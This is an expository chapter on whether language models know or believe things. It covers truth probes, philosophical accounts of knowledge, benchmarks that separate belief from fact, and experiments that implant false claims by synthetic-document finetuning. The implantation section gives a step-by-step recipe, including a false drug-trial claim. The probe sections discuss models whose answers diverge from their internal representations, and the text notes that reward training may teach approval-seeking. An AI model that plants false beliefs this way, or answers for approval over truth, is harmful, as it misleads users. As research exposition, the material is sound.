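An accurate probe may still read off information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The nephew makes good forecasts by assuming the opposite of every tip. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle says, but his uncle doesn't believe them or act on them.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this marker by changing its activations. They showed the model two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked it to label a third. When the third statement was false, they added θ to the activations near its end so that the probe would classify the statement as true. They scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model labelled the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it did true statements.

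In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85, while the direction found by the usual procedure on the same statements scored 0.33. Both probes classified the Spanish translations about equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much a direction affects the model's answers.

The direction for likely text, however, scored 0.70, although it made a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it did so because true translations are also more probable, but they could not fully explain the score. The experiment shows that the model uses the directions, but it is weaker evidence that one of them represents truth rather than likelihood.

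*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It trains probes on likely and unlikely text and tests them on true and false statements. Probes built from the way a layer transforms its input transferred better than probes built from activations. The paper concludes that the better probes capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But a probe trained on likelihood may do well on truth because the true statements in the test were also the likely ones.

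### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model can give a wrong answer when a probe on its activations gives the right one, but this does not necessarily mean the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, perhaps because Sting sang in a band called the Police, while the probe favours "no".

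Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and compared the accuracy of probes with that of the models' answers. For GPT-J, the probe was only slightly more accurate on questions people had typed into a search engine (62.5% against 61.8%). Its advantage was larger on science exam questions (88.6% against 84.1%) and largest on short factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%).

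They sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. When the model was confidently wrong, they called the disagreement confabulation if the probe was unsure and "deception" (their quotation marks) if the probe was confidently right. "Deception" was rare on the search and science questions and common only for the short claims, where the probe also made many errors. They also found that probes and answers did well on different questions, which they call heterogeneity.

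Taking a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's own probability raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%. The model's answers should have added nothing if the probe simply revealed what the model knew and was hiding. The comparison also favoured the probe, because it had trained on labelled examples of each task and the model had seen none. After Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the short claims, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on the search questions. For these models, the gap between probe and answer is poor evidence of lying, because it mostly reflects different ways of extracting uncertain information.

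### True, false and neither

Every probe so far has had to place each statement somewhere between false and true. Some statements fit poorly on that scale, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is correct in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* but describes no real city, or a statement about a town whose name someone has just made up.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that common probing methods rest on flawed assumptions about how models encode truth and falsehood, and that they fail to find reliable patterns that carry over to new data. Their own probe, sAwMIL, avoids three things that an ordinary probe takes for granted:

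- An ordinary probe reads one chosen token. sAwMIL treats a statement as a collection of tokens and learns which of them carry the signal.
- An ordinary probe puts true and false at opposite ends of one line. sAwMIL has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither".
- An ordinary probe gives a verdict on every statement. sAwMIL uses a further set of labelled statements to decide how strong the signal must be for a verdict.

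sAwMIL did better than existing probes across sixteen models and three datasets. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that truth and falsehood were not simple opposites. An ordinary probe uses a single scale, so a statement that scores lower for truth always scores higher for falsehood. Their results suggest two separate scales, and a statement about an invented town can score low on both. When they changed the models' activations along the truth and falsehood directions, the outputs changed too.

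This doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's plots, because a line between the average true statement and the average false one exists however the model represents other statements. Testing whether that line is enough requires a third group of statements that are neither true nor false. But the "neither" statements in this work were synthetic and about invented names, so a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar names instead of the lack of a truth value. Statements about familiar fiction would help distinguish these two possibilities.

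*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* covers statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The fictional statements come from sources such as novels and cartoons, and include "Snozzberry is a type of berry", which uses a word from Roald Dahl. The synthetic statements use made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers". One set of synthetic names imitates the spelling patterns of real names and another imitates those of fictional names, so that strange spelling alone would not explain a difference in results.

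To test how easily models stop accepting true statements, the researchers asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. Then they asked again, with a hundred fictional or synthetic statements on the same subject at the start of the prompt. They counted how many true statements each model called true the first time but not the second.

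The median was 51% or 53% after synthetic statements about cities, depending on the names' spelling patterns. It was 27% after fictional statements and 17% after only the fictional statements that are correct in their stories. For word meanings, the medians were 49% or 67% after synthetic statements, 34% after fictional ones and 29% after those correct in their stories. The difference between synthetic and fictional statements was smaller for medicines. Shorter lists, of 20 or 50 statements, gave similar results.

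These flips don't necessarily mean a model has lost its information about Surat. A hundred sentences about Norminsk and similar places might suggest that the conversation is about an invented world, and a change from "true" to "neither" counts as a flip. Many of the statements that flipped were also unclear or obscure, such as "A violin is a string" and a claim that Lima is in the United States (Ohio has a city called Lima). Still, the fictional lists also contained places that don't exist, and they caused fewer flips. One explanation is that a model can connect Bikini Bottom with a cartoon and keep it separate from real places, but has no such connection for Norminsk.

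Far fewer judgements flipped in the study's version with probes. The researchers retrained the sAwMIL probe with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true, then counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

In the probe version, the model reads each statement alone, so its activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" are the same before and after, and only the probe's labels change. This version therefore doesn't test whether the model stays steady inside while its answers change. The low figures show that a line around the true statements can move to take in the others without losing many true ones. To test the model's internal state, the researchers would have to leave the probe alone and record the activations while the model reads the hundred statements before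 the question.

### What has the probe found?

A truth probe might respond to whether a statement is true, whether people commonly believe it, whether it is likely as text, or whether its subject appeared in the model's training data. In most test sets, these properties are correlated. The belief-stability study estimated familiarity from the probabilities models assigned to the words. By this measure, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones.

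Marks and Tegmark found evidence that likelihood is not the whole explanation, but they say they cannot separate truth from common belief. Even their list of uncontroversial facts includes "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", marked true. Most governments agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it.

Other recent work is more sceptical. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that probes carried over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on tasks of a different kind. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode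 several notions of truthfulness. So a probe that works on both numbers and Spanish words may not work on a legal argument or a summary.

A better test would use statements for which the four explanations predict different scores. The table shows how a probe should score four examples if it tracks only one of these properties.

| Statement | Truth | Common belief | Likelihood | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
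| Tokyo is in France. | low | low | low | high |
| Humans use only 10% of their brains. | low | high | high | high |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. | low | low | high | high |
| Tiztoutine is in Morocco. | high | no common view | low | low |

The last example is a real town that a language model placed in Niger, as Azaria and Mitchell report. A proper test would need hundreds of statements of each kind, in plain and negated forms. Surveys could measure common belief, and the model's own probability for the final word could measure likelihood. Familiarity should be measured from counts in the training text, which requires a model whose training text is public. Estimating familiarity from probabilities, as the belief-stability study had to do, mixes it with likelihood. Researchers could then check which of the four properties predicts the probe's scores when the other three are held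 constant.

A low score for the claim about brains would be evidence that the probe doesn't track common belief, but it could still be tracking expert opinion, since many pages explain that the claim is a myth. To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers could take a model trained only on texts from before 1950, build a probe from undisputed facts, and apply it to the claim that continents drift. Most geologists of the time rejected that claim, so a high score would suggest that the probe was tracking the evidence in the texts rather than expert opinion.

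A low score would be harder to interpret. The probe might be tracking expert opinion, or it might be tracking what the model represents as true, which could itself be wrong. Even a perfect probe would repeat the model's mistakes, because it can only detect what the model represents. Such a probe could help show whether a model is honest, but geologists would still have to determine whether continents drift.

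## Can a model know or believe anything?

A thermometer carries accurate information about the temperature, but few people would say it knows how warm the room is. A language model's activations also carry information about which statements are true, and people readily say the model knows the capital of France. Whether it does depends on what knowledge is. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it, so a model without beliefs would know nothing, no matter how often it answered correctly.

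### Right by luck

Suppose a user asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. It answers 1932, a date that appears on hundreds of accurate pages in its training text. The user then asks for the birthday of an obscure engineer who worked on the bridge. The training text doesn't include it, but the model answers "14 March" just as confidently and happens to be right. If the model knows anything, it knows only the first answer. A grader who checked only the answers would give both the same score.

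On the traditional definition, someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. We can assume for now that the model believes both answers. Its answer about the bridge is justified because it comes from many accurate sources, but its answer about the birthday has no justification. If the user asks for a justification, the model may cite a biography that doesn't exist, so the definition has to require real grounds, not just a readiness to offer them.

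In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to this definition. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. Something similar could happen to the model if its corpus contained a careful biography of another engineer with the same name who was also born on 14 March. The model would then have a good source for its answer, but that source would be about the wrong man.

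According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, regardless of the believer's reasons. Recalling a date that the corpus often repeats is such a process, but filling in a birthday that the corpus never gives is not, since it succeeds about once in 365 attempts. Reliabilism suits language models because it can be applied without deciding whether a network has reasons. However, the same network produces both answers by the same kind of calculation. If we describe the process as "answering questions about dates", it is equally reliable for both, so either both answers are knowledge or neither is. Reliabilists therefore have to say how specifically to describe a process, which philosophers call the generality problem.

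Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, have proposed a safety condition: someone knows a claim only if their belief could not easily have been false. To test this in a model, we could reword the question, sample the answer again, or retrain the model with the texts in a different order. The model would almost certainly still say 1932, but its answer for the birthday would probably change, as DeepSeek's answers about Adam Kalai did. Sampling again isn't enough by itself, because a model set to always choose its most probable token would repeat the same guess. The condition also explains what is wrong with the answer from the other engineer's biography, since that man could easily have had a different birthday.

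The safety condition needs an adjustment for mathematics. The product of 1241 and 123 is necessarily 152,643, so even a wild guess of that number could not have been false. Defenders of safety therefore ask whether the same method could easily have given a false answer to this question or a similar one, and a model that guesses at multiplication fails that test.

### Five definitions for language models

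Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. In their basic sense, a model believes a claim p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as other cities that might be the capital of Germany. Their stronger sense has three conditions:

- The model believes p.
- For every claim q that follows from p, the model believes q.
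- The model believes no claim that implies that p is false.

They also asked philosophers and computer scientists whether they agreed with an informal version of each definition. The table gives the main results.

| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes it in the stronger sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
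| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes it, and there is at least a partial rationale for its answer | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | the model's store of knowledge includes p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because of an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | the model probably meets the true-belief definition, both for p and for relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

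About half of the 105 respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. They volunteered through mailing lists and personal contacts, so they may not represent either profession. The survey also left out the conditions about what follows from a belief, which may explain why many philosophers found "true belief" too weak.

In 2024, when language models were much weaker, Fierro and colleagues asked philosophers and computer scientists whether the models of the time knew anything. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

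To show how the definitions differ, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so on the first definition the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly answered that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs, so on the second definition it did know.

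The first verdict is harsh, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean that mammals in general don't, which allows for exceptions. The stronger sense of belief is too demanding even for people, since anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. The second definition is too easy to meet. A model can write a good explanation that played no part in producing its answer, and the model that read about the wrong engineer could cite a real biography. Fierro and colleagues mention Gettier's challenge when discussing intellectual virtue, but their version of justified true belief doesn't exclude such cases.

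### What would count as a belief?

Four of the five definitions require belief, and high confidence in an answer is a thin account of that. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before researchers call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** The state should generally match the facts on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about.
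- **Coherence:** The model's states should fit together, so that it does not treat both "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.
- **Uniformity:** The same kind of state should represent truth across subjects, for bridges as well as for snow.
- **Use:** The state should help determine what the model says and does.

A state can meet each of the four standards to some degree. Meeting one is not enough, since even an accurate probe may be detecting what people commonly believe. Experimenters can test whether a state meets these standards, but a sceptic can object that a state could meet all four and still not be a belief.

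### Prediction without belief

It would be strange to say that a trigram model believes anything about Paris. Today's pretrained models also predict the next word, but far better. Sceptics argue that predicting text well does not require beliefs, and so is not evidence of them.

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, gives a careful version of the argument. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A model could likewise carry information that its users turn into knowledge.

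Hofweber and colleagues then grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but argue that this isn't enough for belief, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without anything having gone wrong, but if they believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it was false. In pretraining, an internal state is supposed to help predict the corpus, and it succeeds if it lowers the penalty, whether or not what it represents is true.

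This applies even if a model builds a detailed internal picture of the world. Pretraining would favour a simpler but inaccurate picture if it predicted the text better, and by the standard of that task nothing would be wrong with it. The picture would be more like a novelist's notes on where each character lives, which are meant to help with the writing.

Sceptics can also point to models' inconsistent answers. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but name Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A person who believed that Berlin was the capital would not normally change their answer because of the wording. Murray Shanahan, who compares chatbots to actors playing a role, has argued that holding a belief about the world requires being able to revise it in light of evidence from the world,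 which a model that only continues text cannot gather.

In reply, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that natural selection favoured brains for helping their owners survive and reproduce, not for finding the truth. People have beliefs anyway, because getting things right is often useful. If representing the facts about France helps a model predict text about France, pretraining may produce beliefs for a similar reason. This is a good answer to the claim that a system with an aim other than truth can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular model has them.

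It is now less clear that language models fail Shanahan's requirement, since many assistants can search the web and run code, and they change their answers in response to what they find. Evidence reaches a human brain only as nerve signals, so it is a weak objection, by itself, that evidence still reaches the model as more text to continue. A sceptic's better objection is that somebody has to show that the model treats search results as evidence about the world, and doesn't merely write what would usually follow them.

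### Can post-training supply an aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues accept the sceptical argument about pretrained models, but do not think it applies to all language models. If graders reward truthful answers in post-training, the training keeps internal states partly because they help produce truthful answers. Truth then becomes part of what those states are for, and they can be beliefs. Connecting a camera to the model or training it on a corpus that a developer deliberately selected for truth might have the same effect.

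Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model ought to be consistent depends on whether it aims at truth. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because no standard of rationality applies to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs falls short of a standard that does apply. They consider pretrained models to be like the toaster, because a model that matches a contradictory corpus is doing its task well. But if a model aims at truth, contradictory beliefs are a failure, because at least one of them must be false.

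To extend this to degrees of confidence, they need a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* had equated a model's degree of belief with the probability it gives to a missing word. Hofweber and colleagues instead ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" or "indeed". They call the total as(p), and the corresponding total for disagreement ds(p). The model's credence in p, meaning the strength of its belief, is

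cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

For example, a model might have a 0.60 probability of agreeing with a statement, a 0.15 probability of disagreeing, and a 0.25 probability of avoiding the question. Its credence in the statement would be 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8.

If a model aims at truth, its credences in p and not-p should add up to 1. This follows from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which uses a penalty called the Brier score. To calculate the penalty, we square the difference between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then add up the squares. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its penalty is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if p is true, and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if p is false. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, the penalties would be 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair has a lower penalty whether or not p is true, so a model that aims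 at accuracy has no reason to keep the first.

The formula gives every model a credence, including pretrained models that, by Hofweber and colleagues' own account, have no beliefs. It also measures only a model's answers. If a model denies the mirror superstition but represents it internally as true, the formula counts the denial as the model's belief. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method would not work for a model that lies.

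Their argument about the purpose of internal states has the strange consequence that two identical models can differ in whether they are able to have beliefs. Suppose one developer selects a corpus because it is true, and another happens to collect the same texts without caring whether they are true. If they train identical models in the same way, every weight will be the same, but only the first model can have beliefs. Some philosophers would accept this because they think that what something is for depends on its history, as a heart is for pumping blood because of how hearts evolved. But then no experiment on the finished model could settle whether it has beliefs.

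Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. Rewards could then train the model to aim at approval, or even to be indifferent to truth.

A model that gives contradictory answers hasn't necessarily failed as a believer, since it may have learned the contradictions from its corpus. In related work, some of the same researchers trained a new model on partly synthetic text to control the text's consistency. The model's probabilities tracked the inconsistency of the text, which Hofweber and colleagues take as a sign that the norms have some influence. When the researchers tried to change the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of what probability theory requires.

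For a developer who wants a model to tell fact from fiction, what the model's internal states do matters more than their purpose. If a model uses a claim in its reasoning and maintains it when challenged, the claim works like a belief, and experiments can measure how far the model does this.

### The words "know" and "believe"

A model could have beliefs without understanding the word "belief", as toddlers presumably do, or use the word well without having any beliefs. To follow what people tell it, a model needs to understand that if a bridge opened in 1932, "Mary believes the bridge opened in 1942" can be true, but "Mary knows the bridge opened in 1942" cannot.

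In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this with a set of questions called KaBLE. They put 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 24 models. Some questions ask only whether the statement is true. Others ask about the speaker's belief, such as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", or about the belief of someone called Mary or James. Others use chains of knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows that p".

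All the models were worse at acknowledging a user's belief when it was false. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly for true beliefs but 64.4% for false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to the media release in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, which probably means percentage points. When the belief was attributed to a third person, their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. These models were right about 91% of the time when asked whether statements were true, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the difference.

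Small changes in wording also mattered. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that adding "really" to the question lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. This drop is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, because a person might also take "Do I really believe that?" as an invitation to reconsider.

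Knowledge implies truth, so anyone who accepts that Mary knows a claim must accept the claim. According to Dolan, the models reasoned inconsistently about this rule. A model that ignores Mary and checks only whether the claim is true will often answer a question about her knowledge correctly, so a right answer alone doesn't show that a model uses the rule.

### Is the model confused or helpful?

People don't normally ask whether they believe what they have just said. If a user writes "I believe the bridge opened in 1942. Do I believe that?", a model might reasonably guess that they want to know whether the date is right. Correcting a wrong date could then be more helpful than saying "yes".

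Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave KaBLE's first-person belief questions to ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Across questions phrased with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models correctly acknowledged an average of 48.3% of false beliefs. Adding an instruction that their job was not to check facts raised this to 80.7%, while adding an instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%.

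The models can mostly answer the question, but they often answer a different one, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. When another model sorted a sample of the written reasoning, 42.9% of the responses mainly checked the facts. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

Helpfulness doesn't fully explain these errors. The models could write an explanation before choosing "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", so they could have corrected the user and still chosen "yes". In one example, the user said they supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B misread the question. It replied that the question was whether this was true, correctly pointed out the errors and chose "no".

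A high score can also mislead, because the correct answer to every one of these questions is "yes". In one case, Llama 3.1 8B chose "yes" for the bad reason that "the statement is already given as true". The pattern remained when Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a habit of agreeing.

The wording of the belief made a large difference. After "I vaguely remember", accuracy was on average 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. It was 28 points lower after "I believe", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". Fact-checking would produce this reversal, since a model that finds a claim false will agree that the user doubts it.

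Newer models were not always better. Without the added instruction, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs introduced with "I believe", while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged 33%. With the instruction, the Qwen model reached 96%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test any closed frontier models, so their results don't show whether the leading assistants still make this mistake.

Some of what models learn about words like "think" reflects how people use them. In conversation, saying that someone "thinks" something often hints that they are wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* compared 41 open models with people on stories about what a character knows. Both the models and the people were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the text used "John thinks" than when it described where John looks.

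### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but sounds absurd when someone asserts it. Rain can fall without the speaker believing it, but by asserting that it is raining, she presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. A model that understood assertion should therefore accept the sentence when the speaker is not asserting the first part.

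Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. Using 200 claims, they asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and plain contradictions least often, the same order in which people rank them. Rewording the sentences did not make the models accept them more often.

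In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". When the models reasoned before answering, this setting raised their acceptance of Moore's kind of sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with only 6 for ordinary sentences. So the models had learned more than just that a certain string of words is odd.

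Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about what the speaker believes. They described situations and asked which sentences a speaker named Robin could say in each. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked which situations Robin could be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a gate is closed but believes it is open. Asked what she could say, the models answered only that the gate is open. But given the sentence "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they answered that she could be in that same situation. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering.

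The written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of it, and the models often applied a rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin would say. A philosophy student would also name Moore, so that is not a fault in itself. The mismatch is stronger evidence that the models weren't thinking about the speaker, because someone who did should give compatible answers to both questions. But since the questions were all about Robin, they don't show whether a model that can recite the rule about assertion and belief also follows it in its own assertions.

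## Does a model trained on invented facts come to believe them?

Most bakers bake cakes at about 350°F. Suppose researchers finetune a model on thousands of documents in which professionals recommend 450°F, and the model then tells a user to set the oven to 450°F. It may only be repeating a phrase from its training text. But if it also writes that temperature into the software for a smart oven, and defends it when the user objects, the claim works like a belief. Invented facts are useful for studying belief because researchers know where the model got them, and can rewrite the documents to find out which features lead the model to treat a claim as true.

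### How to implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted the cake claim and 23 others by synthetic document finetuning. This means finetuning a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They followed four steps:

1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One of the claims is that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. Its description credits the discovery to a made-up Dr Elena Marconi and cites an analysis of 14 million trades.
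2. A language model listed kinds of document that could support the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It thought of specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and then criticised and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out when calculating the penalty.
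4. They finetuned a finished assistant on the mixture, with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining.

The web pages and the tag make the model less likely to bring up a claim where it isn't relevant. One claim exaggerates the trial results of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model that has learned this claim too strongly might mention Relyvrio to a user who only wants advice about a career in healthcare policy.

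The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, and each claim takes about 20 million tokens of text. Generating that text cost about $80 or $16, depending on which model wrote it. Models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |
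| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment that removed abortion rights. |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in December 2024 failed. |

The cutoff is the date at which the model's original training text ends. Kansas voters in fact rejected the amendment, and that text covered the result, so finetuning had to override it. The claims about events after the cutoff provide little evidence about whether training can replace knowledge with falsehood, because the model had no knowledge of those events to override, and at least one of the claims, about an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event.

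The main experiments used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, with one claim at a time. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of changing a model's answers without finetuning. First, they stated the claim in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, using the best of twenty prompts written by Claude. Second, they used AlphaEdit, which directly alters selected weights to link a subject, such as the best temperature for cakes, to a new answer.

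### Putting the claim to use

Slocum and colleagues set out to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model applies the claim in related contexts and keeps it when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent known truths. These criteria resemble the standards Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief-like states, but they leave out accuracy because the implanted claims are deliberately false.

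To test the first part, they gave the models tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens would presumably need replacing sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers left ambiguous answers out of the scores.

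The finetuned models applied most of the claims, including in tasks several steps removed from the documents. One model finetuned on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompted models also did well. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the models answered direct questions about the claim just as well but applied it less in the indirect tasks. A model can evidently learn to give an answer without learning to use it, so anyone who tests it only with direct questions would overestimate how much it has absorbed.

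### Defending the claim

The methods differed most clearly when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. The finetuned model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The model given the claim only in its system prompt now gave the correct result.

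In another test, the researchers showed the finetuned model its own answer, said a different model had written it, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The model raised a muddled objection about whether courts had blocked a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Finetuned models also kept most of their claims through four rounds of argument with Claude. When Claude objected that such a narrow vote could hardly have had sweeping effects, the Kansas model cited high turnout in rural counties, a detail from its training documents.

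To test whether the finetuned models were only playing along, Slocum and colleagues instructed a model that had not been trained on a claim to pretend it was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When they described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave up many of the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff, while the finetuned models mostly kept them.

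Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case it mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not have rewarded models for questioning what they already believe, which could change in later models.

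The trained models did change their answers when a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most kinds of claim, a detailed false account had a similar effect on the untrained model. Both the trained and untrained models followed an authoritative document when given one, so the change is poor evidence that the implanted claims were weaker than ordinary knowledge.

### Where blatant falsehoods fail

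Finetuning was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. When models were shown the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was likelier, they did not reliably favour the false one for these claims. There is no single answer to whether a model believes a claim like this, because it uses the claim in one setting and rejects it in another.

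The probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for about 60% of the variation in outcome between claims on most tests. Its plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 predicted the outcome only weakly. Blatant falsehoods also needed more varied text. One egregious claim was that programmers routinely mark code with an "ignore below" comment and reviewers skip it. Belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 distinct documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 seen once, while belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell.

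Larger models were no harder to mislead. Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, belief in the six test claims stayed level or rose with size. This counts against the hope that a more capable model will automatically notice that its training text is wrong. However, all of these models are older and weaker than today's best.

### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues first applied a truth probe trained on statements about real things, such as companies, artists and plants. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false. Most claims taught by finetuning passed, apart from the egregious ones. But claims given in a system prompt also passed, although models tended to abandon them when challenged. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish which claims a model will maintain under challenge.

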